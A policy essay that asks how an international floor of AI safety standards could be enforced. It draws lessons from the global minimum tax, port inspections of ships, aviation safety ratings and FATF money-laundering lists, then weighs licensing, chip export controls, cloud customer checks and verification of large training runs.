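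He is right that the forecasts were too high. In *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), the OECD still expected the tax to raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year, or 6.5 to 8.1 per cent of corporate tax revenue. Its latest modelling, which accounts for the American exemption and the states that have stayed out, gives a long-run gain of 3.2 to 5.4 per cent. The warning about investment is harder to judge, because it is based on estimates from other tax changes, and the exclusion for payroll and tangible assets protects much of that investment.

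Michel argues that each country could have taxed its own multinationals without a global agreement, a more awkward point for supporters of international floors. His evidence is that effective rates rose most among groups whose home state applied the parent-state rule. The United States has had its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign earnings since 2017.

The American tax is weaker, though. It mostly averages a company's foreign taxes across countries, so high taxes in one place can offset very low taxes in another. Koch and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that it did not significantly reduce profit shifting. It is also uncertain how many parliaments would have taxed their own companies' foreign profits if they had expected foreign competitors to escape such a tax. The study shows which groups' effective rates rose most in 2024, but it cannot establish whether governments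 would have passed the parent-state rule without an agreement.

The OECD also estimates from its models that, once companies and governments have adjusted, the tax will reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent and differences in tax rates by 19 to 25 per cent, compared with a world without the tax. Most of the gap between high-tax and low-tax countries would therefore remain.

### What low-tax states collected

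Ireland resisted a minimum tax for years but is now one of its main beneficiaries. Multinationals paid it about €1 billion more in tax in July 2026 as the 15 per cent rate took effect (The Irish Times, *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July*, 2026). The finance minister, Simon Harris, expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Total corporate tax reached €10.8 billion in November 2026 alone, but The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links this to strong technology earnings as well as the top-up.

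Guernsey, a small island that taxes most companies at zero, had more reason to worry that they would leave. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) quotes a Financial Times interview in which the head of Guernsey's treasury said fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were relocating because of the tax increase. Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains.

Not all economists had predicted this. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models how havens respond to a minimum tax that exempts small companies. In the model, a minimum close to 15 per cent leads havens to charge small multinationals a lower rate than large ones, which is roughly what Bermuda and Guernsey now do. But the havens' revenue falls in the model, because a smaller tax advantage attracts less profit from abroad, and other countries gain more than the havens lose.

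The early windfalls are not conclusive. Companies take time to rearrange their affairs, and John Vella of Oxford University told the Financial Times that he expects the longer-term effects to become clear only over the next few years. Ireland's own forecast falls from €5 billion to €3 billion a year. A haven may also return some of the money to companies through credits, in which case its revenue would overstate what they had lost.

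The revenue havens collect from the top-up tax matters to the design of a floor mainly because it gives them a reason to keep the tax. A finance minister who has planned a budget around that revenue will not lightly abolish it. However, Koch and colleagues warn that low-tax states may stop collecting the top-up if the backstops weaken and fewer parent states stand ready to collect it in their place.

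### Why a safety backstop would not pay for itself

Part of this design could carry over to AI. If the main markets required the same tests of every developer, wherever it was based, moving to a lax host would save a developer little, just as the group in the example pays €13 million whatever the host decides. States could also agree on the order in which they would step in if a host failed to test.

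Delay does less harm in collecting tax than in enforcing safety standards. Ireland introduced its top-up tax in 2024 and was collecting large sums from it in 2026, and the delay did little harm. But if a host lets a developer release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, another state cannot make up for that two years later. People may already have used the model, and if the developer published the weights, nobody can take them back. A safety backstop would have to work before release, when other states may not yet know that the host has neglected its duty.

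The greater difficulty is that a tax backstop raises money for the state that applies it, while a safety backstop puts a burden on that state. Another government that collects the €8 million in the host's place keeps the money. A government that steps in for a negligent safety regulator has to find scarce experts, pay them and wait for their results. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the government has to keep out a model that its own companies and hospitals want to use. It could charge the developer for the tests, as New York plans to do for its oversight office, but a fee would not make up for losing the model.

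The host's incentives are also reversed. In the tax example, refusing costs the host €8 million. A host that refuses to enforce AI safety rules saves the expense of a regulator and stays attractive to developers. If another country's tests lead the developer to fix a dangerous fault, the host's citizens get the safer model without their government paying for the tests. The backstop could therefore encourage the host to keep refusing. Each of the other states would also prefer that someone else do the testing, whereas with the tax each has a reason to claim the money first.

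A safety floor would therefore need to reward the host state for enforcing it in some other way. One possible reward is control over sensitive information. A developer's secrets are safer if its own government tests the model and other states accept the results than if inspectors from several countries demand access. A host might adopt the floor to avoid those foreign inspections, but only if it believed that other states would pay for them and would bar the model if the developer refused access.

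## Enforcing a floor at the point of entry: ships, aircraft and banks

A state decides who may use its ports, airports and banks, even though it has no police in other countries. Governments have used that power for decades to enforce minimum standards on ships, airlines and financial systems that other governments supervise. The foreign company needs access and suffers most if it loses it, so enforcement is much less of a burden on the state than doing the job of a negligent AI regulator would be.

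### How a port enforces a convention

Suppose a cargo ship on Panama's register calls at Rotterdam. SOLAS, the main maritime safety convention, requires the ship to have working fire doors, lifeboats and much else. Panama, as the flag state, has to check that the ship complies and issue certificates. Most flag states leave this work to classification societies, private bodies that the shipowner chooses and pays. In Rotterdam a Dutch inspector boards the ship and checks the certificates first. SOLAS obliges the Netherlands, as the port state, to accept them unless there are clear grounds for doubt. If the inspector finds a rusted hatch or a crew that cannot lower a lifeboat, that is enough to justify a closer examination. If the ship is unsafe to sail, the Netherlands detains it until the owner makes repairs.

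Detention can cost a ship's owner tens of thousands of dollars a day in lost earnings. If the ship keeps failing inspections, it loses access to every port in the region, for at least three months the first time and eventually permanently.

A port that did this alone might lose business to a more lenient one nearby, so port states can also race to the bottom. To prevent this, 27 maritime authorities from Canada and most of coastal Europe follow common procedures under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which took effect in 1982. According to *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, each authority must inspect every top-priority foreign ship that calls at its ports. Inspectors check compliance with several conventions, including SOLAS and the Maritime Labour Convention.

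The memorandum prevents shipowners from avoiding the rules by registering in a country that never joined the convention. It requires inspectors to give such ships "no more favourable treatment", a rule that already appears in the version printed in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1996). *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* (Lo Piccolo, 2022), a note for users of the Bahamas' ship registry, explains that the rule protects ships of ratifying countries from a competitive disadvantage. The effect resembles that of the minimum tax, because a flag state that stays out of the convention saves its shipowners nothing on voyages to these ports.

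The text reprinted by ISPRA (2016), an Italian environmental institute, allows each port state's authority to enforce only the conventions that its own state has joined. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would have to bind its own developers before it could turn foreign ones away.

### Choosing which ships to inspect

Inspectors cannot board every ship, so the Paris MoU scores each one on its type, age, flag, classification society, management company, past deficiencies and past detentions. Shipinspection.eu's *How are ship risk profiles determined* explains that each criterion is worth up to two points, and that five or more points make a ship high-risk. A tanker gets two points for its type, one if it is over 12 years old and two if its flag is among the worst performers, so it can be high-risk even if it has never been inspected. A high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six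 months after its last one in the region, according to BIMCO (2018), a shipowners' association. A low-risk ship can go two to three years without an inspection.

A flag's rating depends on how often inspectors detained its ships over three years. The Paris MoU compares this record with a detention rate of 7 per cent and allows for chance. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if it has more than about 0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.0651*N*) detentions, on the white list if it has fewer than about 0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.0651*N*), and on the grey list otherwise. For Cameroon, which had 138 inspections, the limits are about 15 and 4. The table uses figures from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

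| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Tunisia has a higher detention rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis but is not on the black list, because its five detentions in 31 inspections could more easily be due to chance. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections get no rating. A similar list of AI host states would have little statistical basis, since even the leading hosts have only a few frontier developers each.

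The lists give flag states a commercial reason to improve. A ship can be rated low-risk only if its flag state is on the white list and has been audited by the IMO, the UN shipping agency. The audits check how states apply IMO conventions and have been compulsory since 2016. The IMO cannot punish a state that does badly, but port states can reward a good record by inspecting that state's ships less often.

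Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands built the world's largest registries mainly by attracting foreign shipowners, and all three are on the white list. This suggests that port inspections can limit how far flag states compete through lax standards, although insurers and cargo owners also demand decent ships. But ships under white-list flags are still detained, and Panama had nearly as many detentions in three years as all ten black-list flags combined, which had 397.

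In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 60 per cent of them. They banned 19 ships and made 688 detentions, which is 4.18 per cent of inspections, up from 2.94 per cent in 2020. The Paris MoU found no particular kind of defect behind the increase and considers it a possible sign of falling standards. In the Black Sea region, the detention rate reached 6.78 per cent in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Inspectors look for the worst ships, so these rates do not describe the average one. A rise could also mean that inspectors have become better at finding bad ships.

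### Whether inspections prevent accidents

The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, regards the falling accident rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate as proof that inspections work, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the two rates can move together for reasons unrelated to inspections, such as newer ships and better navigation equipment.

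Knapp and Heij (2020), in *Improved Strategies for the Maritime Industry to Target Vessels for Inspection*, studied 73,905 ships and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a ship's estimated chance of detention and its chance of a serious accident. Of the ships that had serious accidents in 2018, 60 per cent had not been inspected in the previous three months.

That figure is less bad than it sounds. Inspectors reach only about 21 per cent of the world's ships in a quarter, but they had recently inspected 40 per cent of those that went on to have accidents, so they were choosing risky ships more often than chance would explain. They detained only 4 per cent of these ships, about the usual share in the Paris region, so they seem to have had more trouble recognising the danger once on board. Some owners may have fixed defects on the spot, which would not show up as a detention.

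Knapp and Heij recommend using past accidents as well as past detentions to choose which ships to inspect. Their methods would reduce the number of risky ships that inspectors miss by 14 to 27 per cent compared with random selection. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports that a follow-up study with five years of data suggests better prediction could nearly halve the number missed.

None of this shows what would have happened without inspections. *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008) came closer by matching ships that had accidents with similar ships that had not. Inspections reduced the chance of an accident more in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia than in northern Europe or North America. The researchers think that several authorities may inspect the same ship within a short time, so further visits add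 little. Detention itself mostly had no significant effect. The earlier *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) found a measurable effect of inspections on very serious accidents but not on lesser ones.

Inspections therefore probably prevent some of the worst accidents, but the number of detentions is a poor measure of how many accidents they prevent. An AI regulator would also be unwise to judge its success by how many models it kept out.

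### How airports judge foreign regulators

In aviation, states mainly check the foreign regulator rather than each aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states must recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. This works only if states can find out whether others actually apply the standards.

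ICAO began compulsory audits of its members in 1999. The auditors examine eight elements of a state's safety oversight, including its aviation laws, the number and training of its inspectors, its licensing system and how it corrects problems. If a state fails to deal with an immediate danger, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground any airline.

The United States has power over flights to its own airports. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The FAA applies ICAO's standards to countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It puts countries that fall short in Category 2. Airlines from those countries cannot add American routes, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes.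 Existing flights can continue under closer inspection.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market, while American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The restrictions fell on Mexican airlines even though the FAA had found fault with their regulator, not with them. This gives airlines a reason to press their government for better oversight, whereas in a race to the bottom companies usually press for weaker oversight.

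The penalty is weaker when a country's airlines do little business with the United States. ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Thai Airways had already stopped flying to the United States, so the downgrade had little effect on it. Japan and South Korea had more influence when they stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, because those routes mattered to the airlines.

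### Lists that make banks cautious

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other countries assess whether each state has the necessary laws and whether they work in practice. A state with serious gaps may go on the grey list, which means it has agreed to a plan to fix them and the FATF monitors its progress. The black list is for the most serious cases. The FATF asks all states to make their banks apply extra checks to customers from blacklisted countries, and sometimes to restrict business with those countries. Myanmar joined North Korea and Iran on the black list in 2022.

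One of the FATF's standards requires states to act against black-listed countries, so a state that ignored the list would risk a worse assessment. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar option for AI, in which a state could be certified only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified states. They argue that this reverses the usual problem of collective enforcement, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

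The FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, but banks often become more cautious because the fines for handling criminal money can be enormous. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

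The estimate adjusts for many other economic conditions, but investors may have been leaving some of these countries for reasons the data did not capture. Research on payments suggests a milder effect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records of payments between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. Kudrle (2009), in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, found no consistent effect of earlier blacklists on havens' banking business. Listing probably deters some investors and banks, but it is unclear how many.

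### Why gatekeepers can afford to act

| | Ships | Airlines | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Port | Airport | Accounts and payments at foreign banks |
| What the gatekeeper checks | The ship and its flag's record | The foreign regulator | The country's laws and how well they work |
| Main penalty | Detention or a ban | No new routes | Extra checks and lost business |
| Who bears most of the cost | Shipowner | Airlines of the country at fault | Banks and companies in the listed country |

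In all three industries, the foreign company has to enter a place or sign a contract that the gatekeeper controls. Checking the company at that point costs the gatekeeper little. The Paris MoU's members together carry out only about 45 inspections a day, and a few assessors can examine an aviation regulator that supervises hundreds of aircraft. In finance, banks do most of the daily checking at their own expense.

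The gatekeeper also loses little by refusing entry, because another ship can usually carry the cargo and another bank can usually handle the payment. This is less true of frontier AI, since a leading model may have no equal. The American aviation programme offers a partial answer by freezing expansion instead of stopping existing flights. A state could similarly bar new models from a negligent host while letting its own hospitals and companies keep the ones they already use.

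### The wider record of treaties

A large review of treaty effects gives some support to this kind of enforcement. Steven Hoffman and his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved, as he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale and compared policy areas and treaty designs.

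Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, security and maritime issues did not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. In the other areas, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Audits by ICAO or the IMO might therefore achieve little if no port or airport acted on them.

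The review's evidence is inconclusive. States often join treaties they already intend to follow, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from its members' intentions. The common scale also reflects both the size of an effect and how precisely a study measured it. The result for maritime treaties is weak evidence about port inspections, because the review counted penalties against states, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, whereas ports detain individual ships.

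Its findings on timing are a problem for anyone who relies on legal enforcement. Effects were largest when measured at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once the treaty came into force. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, suggests that the negotiations and the public attention they attract may change behaviour more than the law does. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because those countries already agreed or did not have to weaken the text to satisfy everyone.

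### False papers and political lists

A port can normally inspect only the ships that call there. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships are passing through its members' coastal waters without entering a port. Others sail under false flags, claiming a registration they do not have, or carry fraudulent certificates.

Genuine certificates can be unreliable too. The tanker *Erika* held valid certificates when it broke in two off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later convicted the classification society that had inspected it. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots appeared to have had someone else sit their exams. Within weeks the FAA put Pakistan in Category 2, its rating for countries whose safety oversight falls short of international standards, though later checks cleared many of the pilots.

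The clearest evidence of paper compliance comes from finance. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries, whose governments had done the most to write those rules. Outside pressure may have worked on the havens, while the rich countries applying it neglected firms at home.

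Governments can also use lists against rivals or keep friends off them. Pakistan was on the FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022, and India's foreign minister said in 2021 that it was there because of India's efforts. Pakistan had real gaps in its controls, but the remark made it easier to dismiss the listing as political.

In 2019, the European Commission proposed adding Saudi Arabia and four American territories to the EU's money-laundering blacklist. Saudi Arabia and the United States objected, and EU governments unanimously rejected the whole list within a month. A list of negligent AI hosts would face similar opposition from the start, because the two most important hosts, the United States and China, are also the states best able to retaliate.

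## Enforcing a floor on models, chips and cloud services

Governments control whether companies may sell a frontier model, who may buy the chips that train such models, and who may rent a large data centre, even though a model can reach its users without passing through a port, an airport or a bank. In 2023, Trager and colleagues combined these powers in what remains the fullest proposal for enforcing AI standards across borders.

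### Certifying states

A proposed International AI Organization would set standards and certify only states that had written them into law and could reliably enforce them. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, but would still have to punish violations itself.

Only certificate holders would be able to sell AI products to members or buy advanced chips from them. Exporters of sensitive weapons technology already have a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer whom one exporter refuses cannot go to another. Trager and colleagues prefer such trade measures to a body that reports violations to the UN Security Council, where they expect politics and delay.

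Sanctions normally suffer from free-riding, because a state that bans a negligent host's models loses useful products while everyone shares the gain in safety. The proposal addresses this by making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from the negligent host after a period of notice would lose its own certificate, and the other members would then have to restrict trade with it too, so it would lose more by ignoring the sanctions than by enforcing them.

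How well a ban on AI trade with non-members enforces the floor depends on the members' combined share of the world market. Suppose a small member state values its AI trade with other states in proportion to the size of their markets. If members make up 60 per cent of the world market, the state loses trade with the other 40 per cent by staying in, and with the 60 per cent by leaving. If a member with 25 per cent then leaves, the small state would lose trade with 65 per cent of the market by staying, but with only 35 per cent by leaving. Unless it values the added safety highly, it leaves too, which gives the next state even more reason to follow.

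Trager and colleagues fear that if one of a few key markets left, others would follow. The agreement might then collapse, or survive only in a weaker form that asks members to restrict trade but doesn't require it. States would be reluctant to join at the start for the same reason, so the trade condition should probably take effect only once members account for well over half of the market.

### Three licences and an outdated threshold

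Certified states would have to run a licensing system, and the proposal sketches one with three parts.

1. **Models** trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The developer describes its data, methods and hardware in advance, and the regulator checks that the project really ran on that hardware. The regulator also sets security rules for the finished model.

2. **Firms** that train models above a set amount of computation. They have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.

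3. **Data centres** with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Their operators account for every chip they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse unlicensed firms and projects.

The third licence supports the other two, because a developer without a licence would struggle to find anywhere to train.

The figures were only examples, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the first, a licensing threshold of 10²⁴ operations. That threshold was low even then. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, took 21 times as many operations, and GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷, nearly 1,000 times the threshold, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵. Requiring a licence at 10²⁴ would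 now cover many models far behind the frontier.

The draft floor's threshold of 10²⁶ will also become outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 (plausibly between 10 and 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Regulators could probably cope with dozens of models, but hundreds would overwhelm them unless most needed only a brief check. Raising the threshold would reduce their work, but developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

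The figure for data centres is also out of date. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips are busy 40 per cent of the time, 1,000 of them need a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the two thresholds originally matched. The same chips would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. The largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. With a model threshold of 10²⁶, the data-centre licence could start at around 10,000 chips, which would need more than nine months to reach that threshold. Operators of smaller sites would still have to report customers who spread one training run across several sites.

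### A backstop order, and one case

The global minimum tax lets other states step in when a host does not collect. An equivalent for AI could have four layers.

1. **The host state**, where training takes place, applies the floor first, because it can send inspectors into the data centre.

2. **The developer's home state** takes over if the host has no certified regulator or fails to act. It has power over the parent company wherever the company trains.

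3. **The states where the developer sells** keep the model out until it passes the tests. They choose one institute to run the tests for all of them, charge the developer a fee and share any remaining cost.

4. **The states where chip and cloud companies are based** order those suppliers to stop serving a developer that refuses the tests or releases a model without them.

A safety backstop has to work before a model is released, so the order needs deadlines that run from the start of training. Suppliers should be the first to report, even though they are the last to refuse service, because a cloud company knows about a large training job before any regulator does.

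Suppose a developer has its headquarters in a participating state and rents 30,000 chips for 100 days in a state with no AI rules. At the speed assumed above, the run will pass 10²⁶ operations on day 97. The cloud company reports the job on the first day. The host state has 30 days to show that it is overseeing the run, and does not reply. The home state then takes over and sends in an outside assessor, so the developer gains nothing by training abroad. The developer has to admit the assessor because the home state's courts can reach its directors and main bank accounts.

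If the developer had also moved its headquarters to the host, there would be no separate home state to step in. The states where it sells would take over on day 30 and have 70 days to prepare their tests. Suppose the developer expects sales of $10 billion a year, 60 per cent of them in participating states. It would probably submit to the tests, because a month of testing would delay $0.5 billion of those sales, while refusing would forfeit $6 billion every year.

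During that month, however, the developer could sell the untested model everywhere else, and a customer there could use it to attack a participating state. The participating states would therefore need a stricter rule, under which a developer that releases an untested model anywhere loses access to their markets for, say, a year.

If the developer still refused, the suppliers' home states would act. A cloud company based in one of them could suspend the training run before it finished. If a local company owned the data centre, those states could only block deliveries of new chips, and the run would finish on schedule. The backstop would work well only against a developer that wants foreign customers or rents from foreign suppliers.

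### Keeping a model out of a market

A government can enforce a sales ban mainly against businesses, by fining the developer, telling app stores to remove the product and forbidding local cloud companies to offer it. Some individuals would still reach the model by disguising their location. A few such users hardly matter for a consumer protection rule, but if a model helps with biological weapons, one person's misuse may be enough to cause serious harm. The ban is therefore more useful for putting pressure on the developer than for keeping the model out of the country.

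The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose goes further and covers goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Telling whether an uncertified model wrote part of a program or helped design a car is much harder than tracing certified timber from the forest to the shop, which auditors already do. Trager and colleagues concede that software is difficult to control and point to techniques for marking digital files, but a company could leave the mark out. States would do better to restrict models and the services that run on them, but not other products the models helped to make.

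A market state also has to decide when to trust another regulator. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where it could, but to keep the power to act directly in an emergency. It proposed applying the law to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. This fits the third layer of the backstop well, because Britain would not repeat competent work done elsewhere, but a developer could not escape British law by basing itself in a country with careless regulators.

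### Withholding chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks.

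A chip ban works slowly because it stops a developer from adding computing capacity but doesn't remove the chips it already has. The developer could still finish the model it was training. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a developer that matched the largest data centre when the ban began would have an eighth of the leader's capacity 21 months later.

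The threat would also affect states unequally. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. A small country that hoped to attract developers with lax rules would have to import nearly all its chips, so the ban could ruin its plan. The ban would threaten the United States much less, because US companies design most of the chips.

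Governments already restrict chip exports, but mainly to hold back rivals. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because exporting states would keep their other restrictions. A rival that expected to be refused chips anyway would have little reason to seek a certificate.

Smugglers also get around existing controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, more than three times as many as the developer in the example rented. Trade data are indirect evidence, and the buyers may have spread the chips among many sites, but the figure suggests that enforcing export bans requires a registry and inspections.

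### Checking cloud customers

Cloud companies know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A floor could require them to verify a large customer's identity, ask for its licence and report the computing job, much as banks check whose money they handle. An American executive order of 2023 partly did this by calling for reports on very large training runs and data centres, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

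*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes regular usage reports that keep customers anonymous as a hoped-for addition. One method would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing.

Customer checks have two weaknesses. First, a developer could rent 10,000 chips from each of three companies, none of which would see the whole run. A shared register would solve this if every large provider reported to it. Second, some developers own their data centres. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of its largest site, while Anthropic rents from Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft and Oracle. A customer check would require Meta to report itself, so the state would have to send inspectors.

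### Verifying large training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks for states: checking that known data centres follow the rules, tracking every new chip into a known data centre, and finding undeclared data centres. Of the eight proposals it compares, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include checks on cloud customers.

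At a known site, inspectors could watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of the computation the developer declared. If they were still unsure, the operator could cut the power. Tracking new chips is also feasible, since one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider both tasks technically achievable, although some of the methods are unfinished.

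Hidden sites are harder to deal with. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that analyses satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

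These limits are tolerable for now, because an undetected site of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to pass the draft floor's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms forced states to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the same site would need only a month, and one with 1,000 chips would need less than ten months. Many more developers could then pass the threshold undetected.

A government that concealed a site could do more. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the larger of these could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a month. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Verification could therefore catch most companies that broke the rules, but it could not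 assure one great power that another was complying. *How to Catch a GPU* also does not address legal and commercial obstacles or what states should do once they find a violation.

### Open weights and internal use

Barring the seller does not affect copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. Such copies can already be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

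The host or home state could require testing before publication, and the rule against untested releases anywhere would penalise a developer that published without it. That penalty matters only to a developer that sells something, such as a hosted version of the same model. Caputo and colleagues propose free evaluations and safety certificates to attract open-weight developers. This would probably help small, careful teams that cannot afford testing, but a developer that expected to fail could decline the offer.

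States could also forbid cloud companies to run an untested open model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, but most businesses would still rather rent chips than buy them, so the ban would keep the model out of much ordinary commerce. It would not stop a criminal group with its own hardware. An effective floor for open weights therefore has to include the power to hold back a release. Using that power would sacrifice some benefits because, as Caputo and colleagues note, open models are more transparent, and people who cannot afford proprietary models can use them.

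Conditions on sale also do not cover models that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write software or design their successors. Someone could steal such a model, or the company could lose control of it, before any foreign regulator knew it existed. Market states can respond by making the sale of any of a company's products depend on how it handles all its models. A developer that earns billions from its released models would then have good reason to let assessors examine its internal ones.

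The model licence that Trager and colleagues propose also covers internal use, because licensing begins before training. Computation records and inspections can reveal a training run whether or not the developer plans to sell the result, and five of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include protection for whistleblowers. None of these measures would reach a laboratory that sells nothing, owns its chips and is protected by its host state. If a government funded such a laboratory, other states would have to treat it as an arms control problem.

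### Trade law

Governments that ban imports may have to justify the bans at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix to their proposal that restrictions on AI products and chips would be lawful. They assume that WTO agreements apply to AI, which lawyers dispute.

The WTO's agreements on goods and services both allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think effective controls would probably pass. The case for the controls would be stronger if they followed an international standard, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers relies heavily on such standards.

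In the worked case, the market states would have to hold their own developers to the same tests. They would also find it hard to defend a ban on every AI product from an uncertified state, since they could test each model instead. Admitting any model that passed would be legally safer, but it would ease the pressure on the host state, whose developers could sell abroad even if the state did nothing. A ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI would be even harder to defend legally, because it concerns how a product was made. According to the appendix, it is only arguable that the exceptions extend that far.

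A separate exception lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. For goods, this exception applies only in listed circumstances, such as war or another international emergency. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether those circumstances exist. Withholding chips that a foreign army could use fits this exception better than keeping out a commercial chatbot. The public-safety exception is the better basis for sales bans, and failed tests would be the best evidence.

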